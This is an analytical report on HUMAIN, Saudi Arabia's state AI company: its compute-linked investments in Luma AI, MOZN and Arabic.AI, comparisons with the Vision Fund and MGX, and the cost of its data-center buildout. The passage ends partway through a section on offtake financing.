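| Reported | 19 November 2025 | 4 August 2026 | 1 September 2026 |
| HUMAIN's investment | Undisclosed part of a $900 million round | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Business | AI models that generate video and images | Software against financial crime | Translation and document software |
| The startup's promise | Move a large part of its computing to Saudi Arabia | Develop products with HUMAIN for banks and the public sector | Bring its products to Saudi companies |
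| HUMAIN's contribution besides money | Data centers, and a platform for Arabic-language products | Compute, models and an online marketplace | Compute and models |

### Luma AI

Luma AI sells subscriptions to its video generator, Dream Machine, and builds custom models for film studios and advertising agencies. In November 2025 it announced a $900 million financing round led by HUMAIN, with the venture arm of the chip designer AMD also taking part. A lead investor usually negotiates the terms and often pays the largest share. Neither Luma nor HUMAIN disclosed how much HUMAIN invested, so $900 million is an upper limit.

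Martin (2025), in *Saudi firm backs US AI startup’s $900 million fundraise*, described Luma's promise to move a large part of its data infrastructure to Saudi Arabia as the "key commitment" of the deal. HUMAIN in turn agreed to build Project Halo, a 2-gigawatt cluster of AI chips with Luma as its primary customer. Halo would have more than four times the capacity of all Saudi data centers in early 2026. Luma's chief executive, Amit Jain, said in June 2026 that the company used about 35 megawatts and expected to use 150 by the end of the year, according to MEA Tech Watch's *Luma AI to Relocate Computing Capacity to Saudi Arabia* (2026). Even 150 megawatts would be less than a tenth of Halo's capacity, so most of the cluster would need other customers.

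Amin said that Luma had contracted to buy all of the first 100 megawatts of capacity from a joint venture between HUMAIN, AMD and the network equipment maker Cisco (Reuters, *AMD, Cisco and Saudi's Humain launch AI joint venture*, 2025). Construction had not begun at the time. AMD (2025) expected the venture to start operating in 2026, using its MI450 chips.

That first phase is probably about a year late. AMD (2026) announced at the end of August 2026 that systems with an older chip, the MI355X, were serving HUMAIN's customers in Saudi Arabia, but it did not give the systems' capacity or name the customers. The joint venture's next phase, which will use newer chips and provide up to 250 megawatts, should start coming online only in the second half of 2027. Unless HUMAIN has found Luma space elsewhere, most of the 100 megawatts does not exist yet.

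Luma may already be using compute in Saudi Arabia. Jain said early in 2026, in Semafor's *Video AI startup shifts compute to Saudi as AI chips arrive*, that Luma would start using Saudi compute within weeks and wanted to make the country a global center for its inference. The move was still under way in June, and neither company has said how much compute it involves.

Luma has also moved toward meeting the other half of Amin's rule. In February 2026, Luma AI (2026) announced a Riyadh office and plans to hire engineers, salespeople and creative staff locally, but again did not say how many. The office is to help develop an Arabic-language model for HUMAIN's generative AI platform, HUMAIN Create.

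Besides providing capital and compute, the deal helps Luma find customers. Jain said Luma was talking to PIF and the companies it owns about using Luma's technology. Working with HUMAIN, the Middle Eastern arm of the advertising group Publicis made Luma its preferred supplier of generative AI.

### MOZN and Arabic.AI

MOZN is a Saudi company with staff already in the country, so it did not have to bring anyone. It will use HUMAIN's money to expand abroad, according to the announcement Wamda published. The two companies will jointly develop software for banks and public bodies, starting with financial crime, regulatory compliance and tools for searching an organization's own knowledge. MOZN contributes its products and engineers who work in the customer's offices, while HUMAIN contributes data centers, models and a marketplace where it sells AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks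 for a user.

Arabic.AI, a company from the United Arab Emirates, promised to bring its translation software to Saudi businesses, along with tools that turn old Arabic documents, including handwritten ones, into searchable text. It made the promise in the announcement of its deal, which Wamda also published. It also plans agents that check and draft contracts and tenders. Its sister company Tarjama contributes translation experience, and HUMAIN supplies the computing infrastructure and models. Serving Saudi businesses at scale will probably require more staff in the country, but the companies announced no hiring target.

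These two deals will do little to fill a large data center directly, because translating a contract takes far less computation than generating a minute of video. But HUMAIN gets products it can sell to Saudi banks and ministries, which then pay for the compute the software uses. If that works, the revenue comes from those customers' budgets and not from money HUMAIN gave the startup. The phrase "using Saudi data centers" therefore covers both a customer that needs 100 megawatts and a software company whose clients run its product on HUMAIN's servers.

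### Following the money in an invented example

Suppose HUMAIN invests $100 million in a startup, which agrees to buy $60 million of Saudi compute over three years, or $20 million a year. These figures are invented.

On the first day, HUMAIN pays the startup $100 million for shares. Over the next three years, the startup pays back $60 million in rent for compute, leaving it $40 million for salaries and everything else. Suppose supplying that compute costs HUMAIN $42 million, of which $33 million is for chips and buildings that it must pay for whether or not anyone uses them, and $9 million is for electricity and other running costs. HUMAIN then makes a margin of $18 million, or 30%, on its $60 million of revenue. After three years, it has paid out $82 million more than it has received, and it still owns the shares.

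| What happens to the startup | HUMAIN's final result |
| --- | --- |
| It pays all the rent, and HUMAIN later sells its shares for $300 million | Gain of $218 million |
| It pays all the rent, then fails | Loss of $82 million |
| It fails after one year, and another customer takes over the chips at the same price | Loss of $82 million |
| It fails after one year, and the chips stay idle for two years | Loss of $116 million |

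If the startup fails, HUMAIN loses more than it invested, because it keeps paying for the chips it had set aside for the startup. It could claim the unpaid rent in bankruptcy, where creditors are paid before shareholders, but a failed startup rarely has much left.

In the early years, HUMAIN's accounts would look better than its cash position. HUMAIN would not record the $100 million it pays as an expense, because it receives shares that it values at $100 million, but it would record the rent as revenue as the startup uses the chips. HUMAIN could therefore report a growing business with a 30% margin and take the loss only later, when it writes down the shares. There is some protection against abuse, because if the shares were really worth only $80 million, accountants would generally treat the other $20 million as a discount on the compute and reduce the reported revenue to $40 million.

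In this example, the condition's value to HUMAIN depends on whether the chips would otherwise stand idle. If they would, HUMAIN spends only $9 million more to earn the startup's $60 million, leaving it $51 million better off than with a passive investment of the same size. The condition adds nothing if another customer would have rented the same chips at the same price.

Amin told Martin that the war had not slowed demand for HUMAIN's data centers, and that the world was not building enough capacity. If so, HUMAIN shouldn't need to tie its investments to compute purchases. Customers may want capacity at his prices but be reluctant to be the first to sign up for a building that hasn't been built. He may also care more about skills and prestige than about the rent.

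### Why a state would want conditions

A new data center has to find customers before it has a record of running reliably. A startup may accept that risk in return for an investment, and having one customer makes it easier to approach the next. Lenders may also accept the startup's contract as support for a loan, although they will trust it less than a contract with a hyperscaler.

The two sources of return can also support each other. In the hypothetical example, the $18 million margin on compute recovers almost a fifth of the investment even if the shares become worthless. If cheap compute helps the startup grow, its shares gain value and it rents more chips. Soliman included this growth of companies using Saudi compute in what he described to Hancock as "industrial policy in a venture wrapper".

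The Saudi government has wider aims than either return. The OECD describes the strategy as aiming to make the kingdom a compute hub for emerging markets in Africa and Asia. Engineers whom Luma trains in Riyadh may later found companies or work for other employers there, which would benefit HUMAIN's owner even though HUMAIN would earn nothing from it. Luma and HUMAIN have also said they will run training programs for Saudi professionals and entrepreneurs.

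HUMAIN's terms fit a government policy. On 11 September 2026 the communications minister, Abdullah Alswaha, told an audience in Silicon Valley that Saudi Arabia was building an "integrated model" to attract AI companies, as reported in Arab News' *Kingdom seeks to attract AI companies with computing capacity, capital, market access* (2026). Luma's deal includes computing capacity, capital and market access. The state can combine all three because it controls the investor, the data centers and many of the potential customers.

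A state can reasonably accept a lower financial return in exchange for skills and new industries. But HUMAIN has published no targets for the jobs or data center use it expects from its investment in any of the three companies, which makes it hard to tell whether the policy is working.

### Revenue from the investor's own money

Critics call revenue "circular" when a supplier gives a customer the money to buy its products. Sales then rise without any new money entering the business, and outsiders may mistake those sales for independent demand. In the invented example, HUMAIN's cash covers the startup's entire compute bill.

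Luma's case is less circular than that, because the bill is probably much larger than the investment. Together AI, an American company that rents out compute for AI, expects a 250-megawatt data center it plans with HUMAIN to bring in $5 billion a year, according to the Washington Examiner's *American AI startup to set up camp in Saudi Arabia*. At that rate, 100 megawatts would earn roughly $2 billion a year. The figure probably includes Together AI's own software and profit, so Luma should pay less. But even at half the price, one year's bill would be more than the $900 million round, to which other investors also contributed.

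HUMAIN can also reply that Luma has to buy compute from someone. A startup that already spends most of its money on chips would need the computing it moves to Riyadh even if HUMAIN weren't an investor. The revenue is real in the sense that Luma uses the machines to make videos that people pay for. It becomes doubtful if the startup rents more than it needs, or if HUMAIN overpays for the shares to make up for an unattractive compute contract.

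The best answer would be customers who pay HUMAIN without having received anything from it. In October 2026 Nebius, a Dutch AI cloud company in which HUMAIN has no reported stake, signed a preliminary agreement for up to 50 megawatts of a planned 360-megawatt campus at Neom, the new city Saudi Arabia is building on the Red Sea. Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain’s first customer for AI giga campus at Neom* (2026) reported that the site should open in phases from the last quarter of 2027. On the same day The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reported another 50 megawatts for an American customer. That customer is unnamed, so outsiders cannot check whether HUMAIN has invested in it.

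The Nebius agreement is good evidence of outside interest, but not yet of revenue. The agreement is preliminary, so Nebius can still withdraw, and it would rent the capacity to its own customers, whose demand in late 2027 is unknown. The agreement does suggest that HUMAIN can attract some customers without buying their shares.

### Chipmakers and cloud companies

Other companies have also tied investments to computing deals. In November 2025, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, which committed to buying $30 billion of computing capacity from Microsoft's cloud. In 2026, Nvidia announced a "significant investment" in Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI developer, as part of a partnership to deploy at least a gigawatt of Nvidia's systems.

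AMD is in a similar position with Luma. The law firm Latham & Watkins (2026) advised AMD on its investment in Luma and on the partnership behind the Saudi cluster. AMD helps finance Luma, Luma agrees to rent from the joint venture, and the joint venture buys AMD's chips. As a minority shareholder in the venture, AMD also takes a share of any profit or loss. Anyone who treated AMD's investment, Luma's rent and the venture's chip orders as separate signs of demand would count some of the same dollars more than once.

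The ratio of purchases to investment varies widely between deals. Anthropic's commitment is at least six times Microsoft's investment, so most of the money has to come from elsewhere. In the invented example, the purchase is only 0.6 times the investment. Outsiders can't calculate the ratio for the Luma deal without knowing HUMAIN's share of the round and the price of Luma's compute.

HUMAIN also risks more than Nvidia when it invests in a customer. Nvidia sells chips at a very high margin and is typically paid around delivery, so if the customer fails a year later, Nvidia loses the value of its shares but keeps its profit on the chips. HUMAIN buys the chips and earns the money back slowly, while newer chips reduce what it can charge. If it has built capacity for one customer and that customer fails, HUMAIN could lose both the value of its shares and the income it needs to recover the cost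 of the chips.

### Several losses at once

If Luma got into trouble, HUMAIN could lose the value of its shares and the rent on 100 megawatts of data center capacity at the same time. An ordinary venture investor or data center owner would face only one of those losses. Luma would also stop work on the Arabic model and might close its Riyadh office.

Luma's size makes this a serious risk. The research firm Sacra's *Luma AI* profile estimates that its revenue was running at $8 million a year in December 2024. Luma was using 35 megawatts by June 2026, so it has almost certainly grown a great deal since then. But to pay a compute bill of $1 billion a year from its own sales, it would need about 125 times the December 2024 figure. Until its sales reach that level, it will depend on investors to pay the bill. The bill is much larger than HUMAIN's investment, which makes the revenue less circular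 but also makes it less certain that Luma can pay.

HUMAIN's defense is that many kinds of AI companies can use the chips, so during a shortage it might replace Luma within weeks, as in the third row of the example. This defense is fair if a single startup fails for reasons of its own. It is much weaker if investors lose confidence in AI startups generally, because many companies would then give up compute at once and rents would fall along with share prices. Spreading the money over more startups wouldn't remove that risk, and xAI adds to it because it is both an investment and a planned customer.

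A revenue-sharing agreement exposes HUMAIN to less risk than an investment because it does not require HUMAIN to buy shares. According to Techstrong.it, Together AI will use HUMAIN's chips and give it part of the resulting revenue. HUMAIN still depends on Together AI to find users and could be left with idle chips. Such an agreement would suit an established company that has plenty of capital and needs only machines and electricity.

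### Companies with better offers

Startups with other offers may refuse HUMAIN's conditions or bargain for easier ones. Two agreements that HUMAIN announced around the same time as the MOZN and Arabic.AI deals suggest that stronger partners get looser terms.

Mistral, the leading French developer of AI models, agreed in August 2026 to work with HUMAIN on models for cybersecurity, voice and Arabic. Mistral (2026) valued the collaboration at hundreds of millions of euros but said only that it would "explore" using HUMAIN's data centers. A week later, HUMAIN agreed to host the open-weight models of Reflection AI, an American developer. A compute purchase by Reflection was also still "under exploration", according to The Datatech Times' *HUMAIN and Reflection AI partner on Saudi sovereign deployment* (2026).

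Neither announcement mentioned an investment by HUMAIN, so neither breaks Amin's rule. But they show that an AI developer can work with HUMAIN without first committing to its data centers. If HUMAIN later bought shares in Mistral, the terms would be a good test of whether the rule holds for a company with many other sources of money.

Luma, however, accepted HUMAIN's terms even though it already had Andreessen Horowitz, Amazon and Nvidia among its backers. Video models need so much computation that a large supply of chips at a lower price may well have made the condition attractive. If HUMAIN's prices are 30% lower, a startup that would pay $60 million elsewhere saves $18 million. A small software company with a compute bill of $500,000 saves $150,000, which would hardly affect its choice of investor. The condition is therefore likely to attract companies that use a lot of compute, and HUMAIN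 may have to win over others by bringing them customers or paying more for their shares.

### Data that has to stay in its own country

A startup may be unable to move its work to Saudi Arabia even if it wants to. The European Union's privacy law restricts sending personal data to countries that do not offer equivalent protection, and banks and hospitals often add their own restrictions. The fund is to have an office in France, and a French company that processes medical records might be unable to run that service in Riyadh at any price.

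In 2025 Saudi Arabia was preparing a law that could place a data center under the jurisdiction of its tenant's home country, according to EnterpriseAM's *PIF-Backed Humain to launch USD 10 bn AI VC fund this summer*. A French startup's machines in Riyadh would then be subject to French law. EnterpriseAM doubted that this would satisfy the EU's rules. A European regulator would also want to know what happens if the Saudi authorities, who control the building and HUMAIN, demand the data anyway. Amin offered customers real-time audits of how their data is used, which would help them detect misuse but could not prevent a seizure.

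The condition leaves startups some room, because it covers only part of their computing and they can meet it with staff instead. The French company could keep its patients' records in France and train a model on public data in Saudi Arabia. Luma can move much of its work, since making a video from a text prompt often involves no sensitive data. Distance also matters little for Luma. If a clip takes a minute to generate, a customer in California will not notice the fraction of a second the request takes to reach Riyadh.

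Rules that keep data in the country help MOZN and Arabic.AI. A Saudi bank that must keep its customers' records in the kingdom can't easily send them to a server in Virginia, so it has a reason to buy software that runs on HUMAIN's machines. Such rules protect HUMAIN's home market but also limit how much work it can draw from Europe, and the home market uses much less compute so far.

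## Earlier large technology funds backed by Gulf states

Gulf states have backed technology funds several times larger than the one HUMAIN plans. SoftBank's Vision Fund, which PIF helped to start in 2016, raised almost all of its $100 billion target. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment firm, exceeded its target when it closed its first fund in July 2026. A third plan, for a $40 billion AI fund with Andreessen Horowitz, seems never to have got past talks. Three cases are too few to give a success rate, and the full record is probably worse than two out of three because people tend to forget plans that fail quietly.

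### SoftBank's Vision Fund

SoftBank is a Japanese technology investor led by its founder, Masayoshi Son. It announced the Vision Fund in October 2016, two days after signing a non-binding memorandum with the Public Investment Fund (PIF), according to PIF's *SoftBank Group Corp. to establish SoftBank Vision Fund* (2016). Seven months later, SoftBank (2017) reported a first major closing with more than $93 billion in commitments.

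PIF had promised up to $45 billion of this and Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund, $15 billion, according to Gulf Business' *Saudi/Abu Dhabi-backed SoftBank fund closes with $93bn of capital* (2017). SoftBank raised its own commitment from $25 billion to $28 billion, according to E-Commerce Times' *Softbank Vision Fund Attracts $93B From Gulf States, Apple, Others*. SoftBank and the two Gulf states therefore committed about 95% of the money, leaving about $5 billion for the other named investors, Apple, Foxconn, Qualcomm and Sharp. If HUMAIN announces its fund with a list of famous companies, the amount each has promised will matter more than the names.

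A SoftBank subsidiary in Britain managed the fund and chose the investments. PIF supplied almost half of the money as a limited partner. The fund was to invest globally, and there is no sign that startups had to move staff or computing to Saudi Arabia.

Part of the investors' money was preferred equity, which earns a fixed payment, or coupon, before ordinary shareholders receive any profit. With a 7% coupon, for example, $10 billion of preferred equity would earn $700 million a year even if the startups did badly. This protects its holders, but the fund may have to borrow or sell shares early to pay the coupon.

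By the end of June 2026, investors had committed $98.6 billion to the fund, and it had spent $87.8 billion on investments, according to SoftBank (2026). Those investments had gained $29.1 billion, or 33%, before fees and taxes. The fund had paid out $71.1 billion, including coupons and borrowed money. Investors had $1.28 for each dollar they had paid in, counting the payouts and the estimated value of what remained in the fund.

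That is a modest result for nine years. It would amount to less than 3% a year if investors had paid in everything at the start and received everything at the end. The actual rate depends on when the money moved, and it will differ between preferred and ordinary investors. HUMAIN's estimated 35% gain on SpaceX in under ten months is slightly larger than the Vision Fund's percentage gain on its whole portfolio in nine years, but it is much easier to make one good purchase than to earn a good average return across $88 billion.

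### Why the second fund was different

Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman told Bloomberg in October 2018 that PIF would put another $45 billion into a second Vision Fund, but it never did. SoftBank launched the fund in 2019 and ended up supplying most of the money itself.

SoftBank sought money for a second fund when the first was only two years old, so investors had little idea how the first would turn out. Then WeWork, an office-rental company in which SoftBank had invested billions, abandoned its planned stock market listing in September 2019 and lost most of its value. This probably hurt the fundraising most, because it cast doubt on how SoftBank valued startups. PIF may also have wanted to keep more of its money for projects in Saudi Arabia.

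For years, investors who stayed out of SoftBank's second Vision Fund seemed to have made the right choice. *Message from SoftBank Vision Funds CEO* (Clavel, 2026) reported that the fund gained $44.7 billion in the year to March 2026, bringing its total gain since it started to $21.8 billion. This implies a total loss of about $23 billion a year earlier. The recovery came from SoftBank's stake in OpenAI, which gained $45 billion that year, according to Quartz (2026). The fund's other investments together therefore lost a little.

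SoftBank has since made the second fund even more dependent on OpenAI. By the end of July 2026 it had invested $55 billion in the company and planned to add $10 billion in October. SoftBank could wait years for the recovery because most of the money was its own, but pension funds in a HUMAIN fund might be less willing to wait.

### The $40 billion fund PIF discussed in 2024

In March 2024, the New York Times cited three unnamed people in reporting that Saudi Arabia planned a $40 billion AI fund (summarized in Bhat, 2024, *Saudi Arabia to create $40bn AI fund*). PIF officials had discussed a partnership with Andreessen Horowitz and other financiers, and the fund was to launch in the second half of that year. Two people told CNBC that the talks had been going on for months, according to Newsio's *Saudi Arabia reportedly in talks with VC firms like Andreessen Horowitz* (2024).

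Kate Clark, a reporter at The Information, wrote only that the Saudi government had "considered" such a fund. She wrote that its size would rival PIF's stake in the first Vision Fund. The headline on Bhat's article, that Saudi Arabia is "to create" the fund, suggests a decision that nobody had announced.

The fund did not launch in the second half of 2024. HUMAIN took over the talks with Andreessen Horowitz in 2025, by which time the planned amount had fallen from $40 billion to $10 billion. Neither side seems to have explained the reduction. PIF had $925 billion in assets, enough on paper to provide $40 billion, but much of that value was in companies and construction projects that it could not quickly turn into cash.

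Silicon Canals' *Saudi Arabia launches $40B tech fund as Gulf states race to diversify* reports that the kingdom has announced the fund. Neither PIF nor Andreessen Horowitz appears to have confirmed this, and it is most likely a mistake.

### MGX

MGX is a closer precedent for HUMAIN's fund because it is a state-backed Gulf investor that focuses on AI. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic Deals Power Abu Dhabi’s $100 Billion AI Bet* (2026), Abu Dhabi conceived MGX in 2023, soon after ChatGPT launched. It set up the company in 2024. The founding partners are Mubadala and G42, an Abu Dhabi company that sells AI and cloud computing. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), chairs MGX.

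The National's *Abu Dhabi's AI investment firm MGX raises $49bn for new fund* (2026) reported on 1 July that MGX had raised $49 billion for MGX Fund I, against a target of $45 billion. MGX had established the fund almost 26 months earlier, on 8 May 2024, according to *MGX Fund I LP* in the public register of ADGM, Abu Dhabi's financial center. So it isn't alarming in itself that HUMAIN has raised no known money in the 18 months since its first announcement. But MGX's fund had a legal form and a registered manager, and by the time it closed it had invested in 14 companies, so later investors could examine those investments before they signed.

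*MGX AI fund hits $50bn as Abu Dhabi courts outsiders* (Dina, 2026) reports that Abu Dhabi was relying on outside investors for the first time. Bloomberg's sources said these investors included pension funds, large institutions and sovereign wealth funds from the region, according to Bu Shuqing in the Chinese outlet Wallstreetcn. MGX has not named them or said how much came from Abu Dhabi's own state funds. So although the $49 billion raised is a firm figure, it is a poor measure of how much private investors trust MGX.

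MGX has invested in most of the leading American AI developers. In 2026 it co-led a $30 billion round for Anthropic and a $122 billion round for OpenAI, and joined another $65 billion round for Anthropic, according to Ya Libnan's *UAE’s MGX raises one of the biggest AI funds ever* (2026). It also invested in the same xAI round as HUMAIN. MGX took part in the roughly $40 billion purchase of the American company Aligned Data Centers and paid $2 billion for a stake in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance.

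Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq in November 2026. On 19 November, MGX's stake in the company had an unrealized gain of about $20 billion, according to a spokesperson's statement to Bloomberg, reported in *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* (Varghese, 2026). That is around twenty times HUMAIN's estimated gain on SpaceX. It is unclear how much of MGX's gain belongs to its fund's investors. *Abu Dhabi's MGX Closes $49B AI Fund, Exceeding Target* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East) names six of the fund's 14 companies, including OpenAI and SpaceX but not Anthropic. Anthropic may be one of the other eight, or MGX may hold some of its Anthropic shares outside the fund.

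MGX seems to have no public rule like Amin's. It planned to put up to 80% of its portfolio into US projects, according to *UAE's MGX Closes $49B AI Fund, Anchored in US AI Ecosystem*, a promotional article from UAE Preferred. In France, it is helping to develop data centers to which Mistral will have priority access, instead of asking the startup to come to Abu Dhabi. MGX can invest in a company that wants only money from Abu Dhabi, though the UAE may still gain business from these relationships, particularly through G42.

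### HUMAIN's plan beside the others

| Plan | Announced or reported | Raised | Invested | Who chooses the companies | Local conditions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vision Fund, 2016 | $100 billion | $98.6 billion | $87.8 billion | SoftBank | None known |
| PIF and Andreessen Horowitz, 2024 | $40 billion, from unnamed sources | Nothing known | Nothing known | Never settled in public | None reported |
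| MGX Fund I, 2024 | $45 billion | $49 billion | Undisclosed amount in 14 companies | MGX | No public rule |
| HUMAIN's planned fund, 2025 | $10 billion or more | Nothing known | Nothing known | Undisclosed | Saudi computing or staff |

One state committed nearly half of the Vision Fund's money, and the fund's manager added $28 billion of its own. MGX had Mubadala's backing and a series of purchases to show investors. HUMAIN has also made some purchases, but no one is known to have committed money to its planned fund.

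HUMAIN would also be the only one of these investors with an explicit local condition, so the two successful funds can't show whether investors or startups would accept one at this scale. A reasonable guess is that HUMAIN will start with a smaller first closing, funded mostly by its owners, and seek outside money after the fund has made some investments. Announcing $10 billion or more in signed commitments at launch would be a better start than the precedents suggest.

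### How large a $10 billion fund would be

A single $10 billion fund is very large by ordinary venture capital standards. Andreessen Horowitz announced in January 2026 that it had raised about $15 billion, but it split the money among several funds, the largest with less than $7 billion. A month earlier, Lightspeed had announced just over $9 billion, also for several funds. Both firms invest heavily in AI.

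HUMAIN's fund would be small compared with those of the investors who finance the leading AI developers. MGX Fund I is almost five times as large, and MGX as a whole planned to invest up to $10 billion a year, according to Bu. SoftBank's Vision Funds invested more than $37 billion in the year to March 2026.

AI companies raised $211 billion in 2025, according to figures that Clavel cites, and $416.6 billion in roughly the first half of 2026, according to Ya Libnan. If HUMAIN's fund invested $2.5 billion a year, that would equal a little over 1% of the 2025 total. More than half of the 2026 money went to OpenAI and Anthropic in the three rounds that MGX joined. HUMAIN's entire fund would have covered about 8% of OpenAI's March round.

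The fund would therefore have little bargaining power over the largest developers, which can easily raise $10 billion elsewhere, but much more over companies like Luma, whose entire funding round was $900 million.

### The debate over Gulf state money in AI companies

Critics of these investments worry about human rights, security and political influence. The human rights argument became prominent after Saudi agents murdered the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in Istanbul in October 2018. American intelligence agencies concluded that Mohammed bin Salman had approved the operation, but he denies ordering it. He chairs both PIF and HUMAIN, so a startup that takes HUMAIN's money can't easily distance itself from him. Critics say such deals improve the reputation of governments that jail dissidents, and that AI could make those governments' surveillance more effective.

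Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, suspended his role on Neom's board in response to the murder. By 2023, venture investors seemed more comfortable with Saudi money, according to Fortune (2023). Both founders of Andreessen Horowitz spoke that year at a Miami conference held by a Saudi-backed institute. In 2024, OpenAI accepted money from MGX, a UAE investor, Trends MENA reported. Like Saudi Arabia, the UAE is not a democracy.

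Anthropic's position has also changed. In March 2024, CNBC reported that the company had ruled out Saudi investors on national security grounds when the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX was selling its shares in Anthropic. In July 2025, Wired published a message in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told staff that the company would seek money from the Gulf. He admitted that this would probably enrich authoritarian rulers and said he wasn't happy about it. His main argument was that rivals were taking the money, and that without it Anthropic would struggle to stay among the leading developers. This argument has some force for a single company, but every company can make it, so it provides no basis for deciding where to stop.

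Amodei wanted purely financial investments that gave the investor no control. A small shareholder has few votes, and HUMAIN's estimated share of the votes in SpaceX is close to zero. But an investor can also have influence because a company that expects it to join the next funding round has a reason not to offend it. Amodei acknowledged this risk. MGX, for example, has now invested in OpenAI at least six times. The risk is smaller for a company with many other sources of money. Anthropic should now be able to do without any one investor, since investors ordered nearly seven times as many shares as it offered in its listing.

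Investors also learn about the companies they fund. In October 2026, MGX's board noted strong revenue growth at Anthropic and OpenAI while they were preparing for possible listings, according to Varghese. The board's chairman is also the UAE's national security adviser. Revenue figures are far less sensitive than a model's parameters, and nothing suggests that MGX has had access to the parameters of either company's models. American officials have worried more about G42, which they feared could pass technology to China. G42 said in 2024 that it had sold its Chinese holdings.

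OpenAI's defense concerns its partnerships with governments more than its shareholders. In 2025 it argued that helping other countries build AI systems would give them a democratic alternative to authoritarian AI. This is a reasonable argument about which country's technology a government buys, but it doesn't settle how that government will use the technology.

Amodei distinguished between accepting Gulf money and putting large AI training centers in the Gulf, which he still considered dangerous because it would give authoritarian governments control over part of the AI supply chain. HUMAIN's condition makes it harder for startups to keep the two separate. A startup can take MGX's money and keep its machines in Texas, but one that met HUMAIN's condition by moving its computing would have a Saudi state company as both its shareholder and its data center provider, and would find it harder to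 leave if the two disagreed. Hiring staff in Riyadh instead would keep the startup's models out of Saudi data centers, though those employees would still be subject to Saudi law.

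## How HUMAIN pays for its data centers

The data centers HUMAIN wants by 2030 would cost $33 billion to $36 billion at the rate Amin quotes, excluding chips. Its venture fund would be smaller, at $10 billion. HUMAIN depends heavily on PIF and Aramco for both projects.

### The capacity targets

In May 2025 Amin gave the Financial Times two targets, 1.9 gigawatts by 2030 and 6.6 gigawatts by 2034. He put the cost at about $77 billion, according to EnterpriseAM. By August the 2034 target had fallen to 6 gigawatts, Semafor reported, and it has stayed near that level. The 2030 target later rose. Amin told Martin in September 2026 that HUMAIN had declared "a build towards 3 gigawatts", and Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026) gives 2030 as the date.

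HUMAIN appears not to have explained how it will build over 50% more capacity in the same time. It may be counting more of its partners' capacity. It agreed to set up a joint venture with the phone company stc, in which HUMAIN holds 51%, for up to a gigawatt, according to Arab News' *PIF-backed Humain secures up to $1.2bn to expand AI infrastructure*. The venture with AMD and Cisco is also meant to reach up to a gigawatt by 2030. If both ventures count in full toward the 3 gigawatts, other companies will pay for a good part of the total.

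### What is running now

HUMAIN seems never to have published its operating capacity. In August 2025, Amin expected sites in Riyadh and Dammam to open in the second quarter of 2026 with up to 100 megawatts each, according to Bloomberg Law's *Saudi’s Humain to Open Data Centers With US Chips in 2026* (2025). No one seems to have announced that either site reached that size. HUMAIN's known operations include the AMD systems that were serving customers by August 2026 and an inference center with Groq chips.

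Saudi Arabia had 467 megawatts of data center capacity in early 2026, and stc's subsidiary Center3 had built nearly half of the country's data centers, according to Fortune (2026). If Center3's sites are of average size, HUMAIN and all other operators shared about 250 megawatts, and HUMAIN's part was probably well below that.

Two more projects are under way. Al Moammar Information Systems (MIS), a Saudi contractor, has a contract worth 8.77 billion riyals ($2.3 billion) for 250 megawatts (Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026)). At Oxagon, Neom's industrial district, HUMAIN and the developer DataVolt have begun the first 100 megawatts of a planned 1.5-gigawatt campus (MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data center work* (2026)). The capacity under way at the two projects totals 350 megawatts, about 12% of the 2030 target.

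Other projects are at an earlier stage. In October, HUMAIN invited bids for another 100 megawatts in Riyadh, with an option to double it. According to MEED's *Contractor wins 6GW data centre campus infrastructure* (2026), HUMAIN has also chosen a contractor for the infrastructure of a 6-gigawatt campus on an "early contractor involvement" basis. That usually means the contractor helps with the design before the two sides agree on a final price.

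HUMAIN and its partners must open roughly 700 megawatts of data center capacity a year for four years to reach 3 gigawatts by the end of 2030. Each year's addition would be one and a half times Saudi Arabia's total capacity in early 2026.

### What a megawatt costs, with and without chips

Amin told Martin to assume $11 million to $12 million per megawatt, which he called the industry average. Multiplying that by 3,000 megawatts gives the $33 billion to $36 billion. The 2025 estimate of $77 billion for 6,600 megawatts also falls in that range, at $11.7 million per megawatt.

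Amin did not say whether that includes chips, but construction prices strongly suggest that it doesn't. The MIS contract is worth $9.4 million per megawatt. MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026) estimates the value of the new Riyadh contract at $1 billion, or $10 million per megawatt, for engineering, equipment and construction. Land, design and a grid connection would bring the cost of a data center without chips to about Amin's figure.

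Chips could easily double it. There are three ways to estimate their price, and all of them are rough:

- In November 2026 HUMAIN arranged a loan of up to $293 million for GPUs that will use about 25 megawatts. That is $11.7 million per megawatt, and the chips may cost more, because lenders rarely cover the full price of anything.
- HUMAIN's latest order from Nvidia is for about 27,000 GPUs in 84 megawatts, according to EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026), or some 320 per megawatt. If each one costs $50,000 with its share of servers and cables (an assumed price), the chips add $16 million per megawatt.
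- In May 2025, AMD (2025) announced that it and HUMAIN would invest up to $10 billion in 500 megawatts of AI compute. That is $20 million per megawatt. If it covers the buildings as well, it leaves only $8 million or $9 million for chips.

Filling 3 gigawatts with chips it owns would therefore cost HUMAIN between $25 billion and $50 billion, in addition to the cost of the buildings. Amin said HUMAIN builds data centers to order for hyperscalers, which then buy the GPUs themselves, so it won't have to buy all the chips. But he is also expanding the inference business, for which HUMAIN needs its own GPUs. Those will need replacing after perhaps five years, while a building can last for decades.

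### Borrowing against a customer's contract

HUMAIN wants lenders and outside investors to pay for most of its data centers. Amin told Martin that the first thing they ask is, "Okay, who's your offtaker?" An offtaker is a customer who has signed an offtake agreement, a long-term contract to buy what a facility produces. For decades, developers have used these agreements to raise money for power plants and gas terminals.

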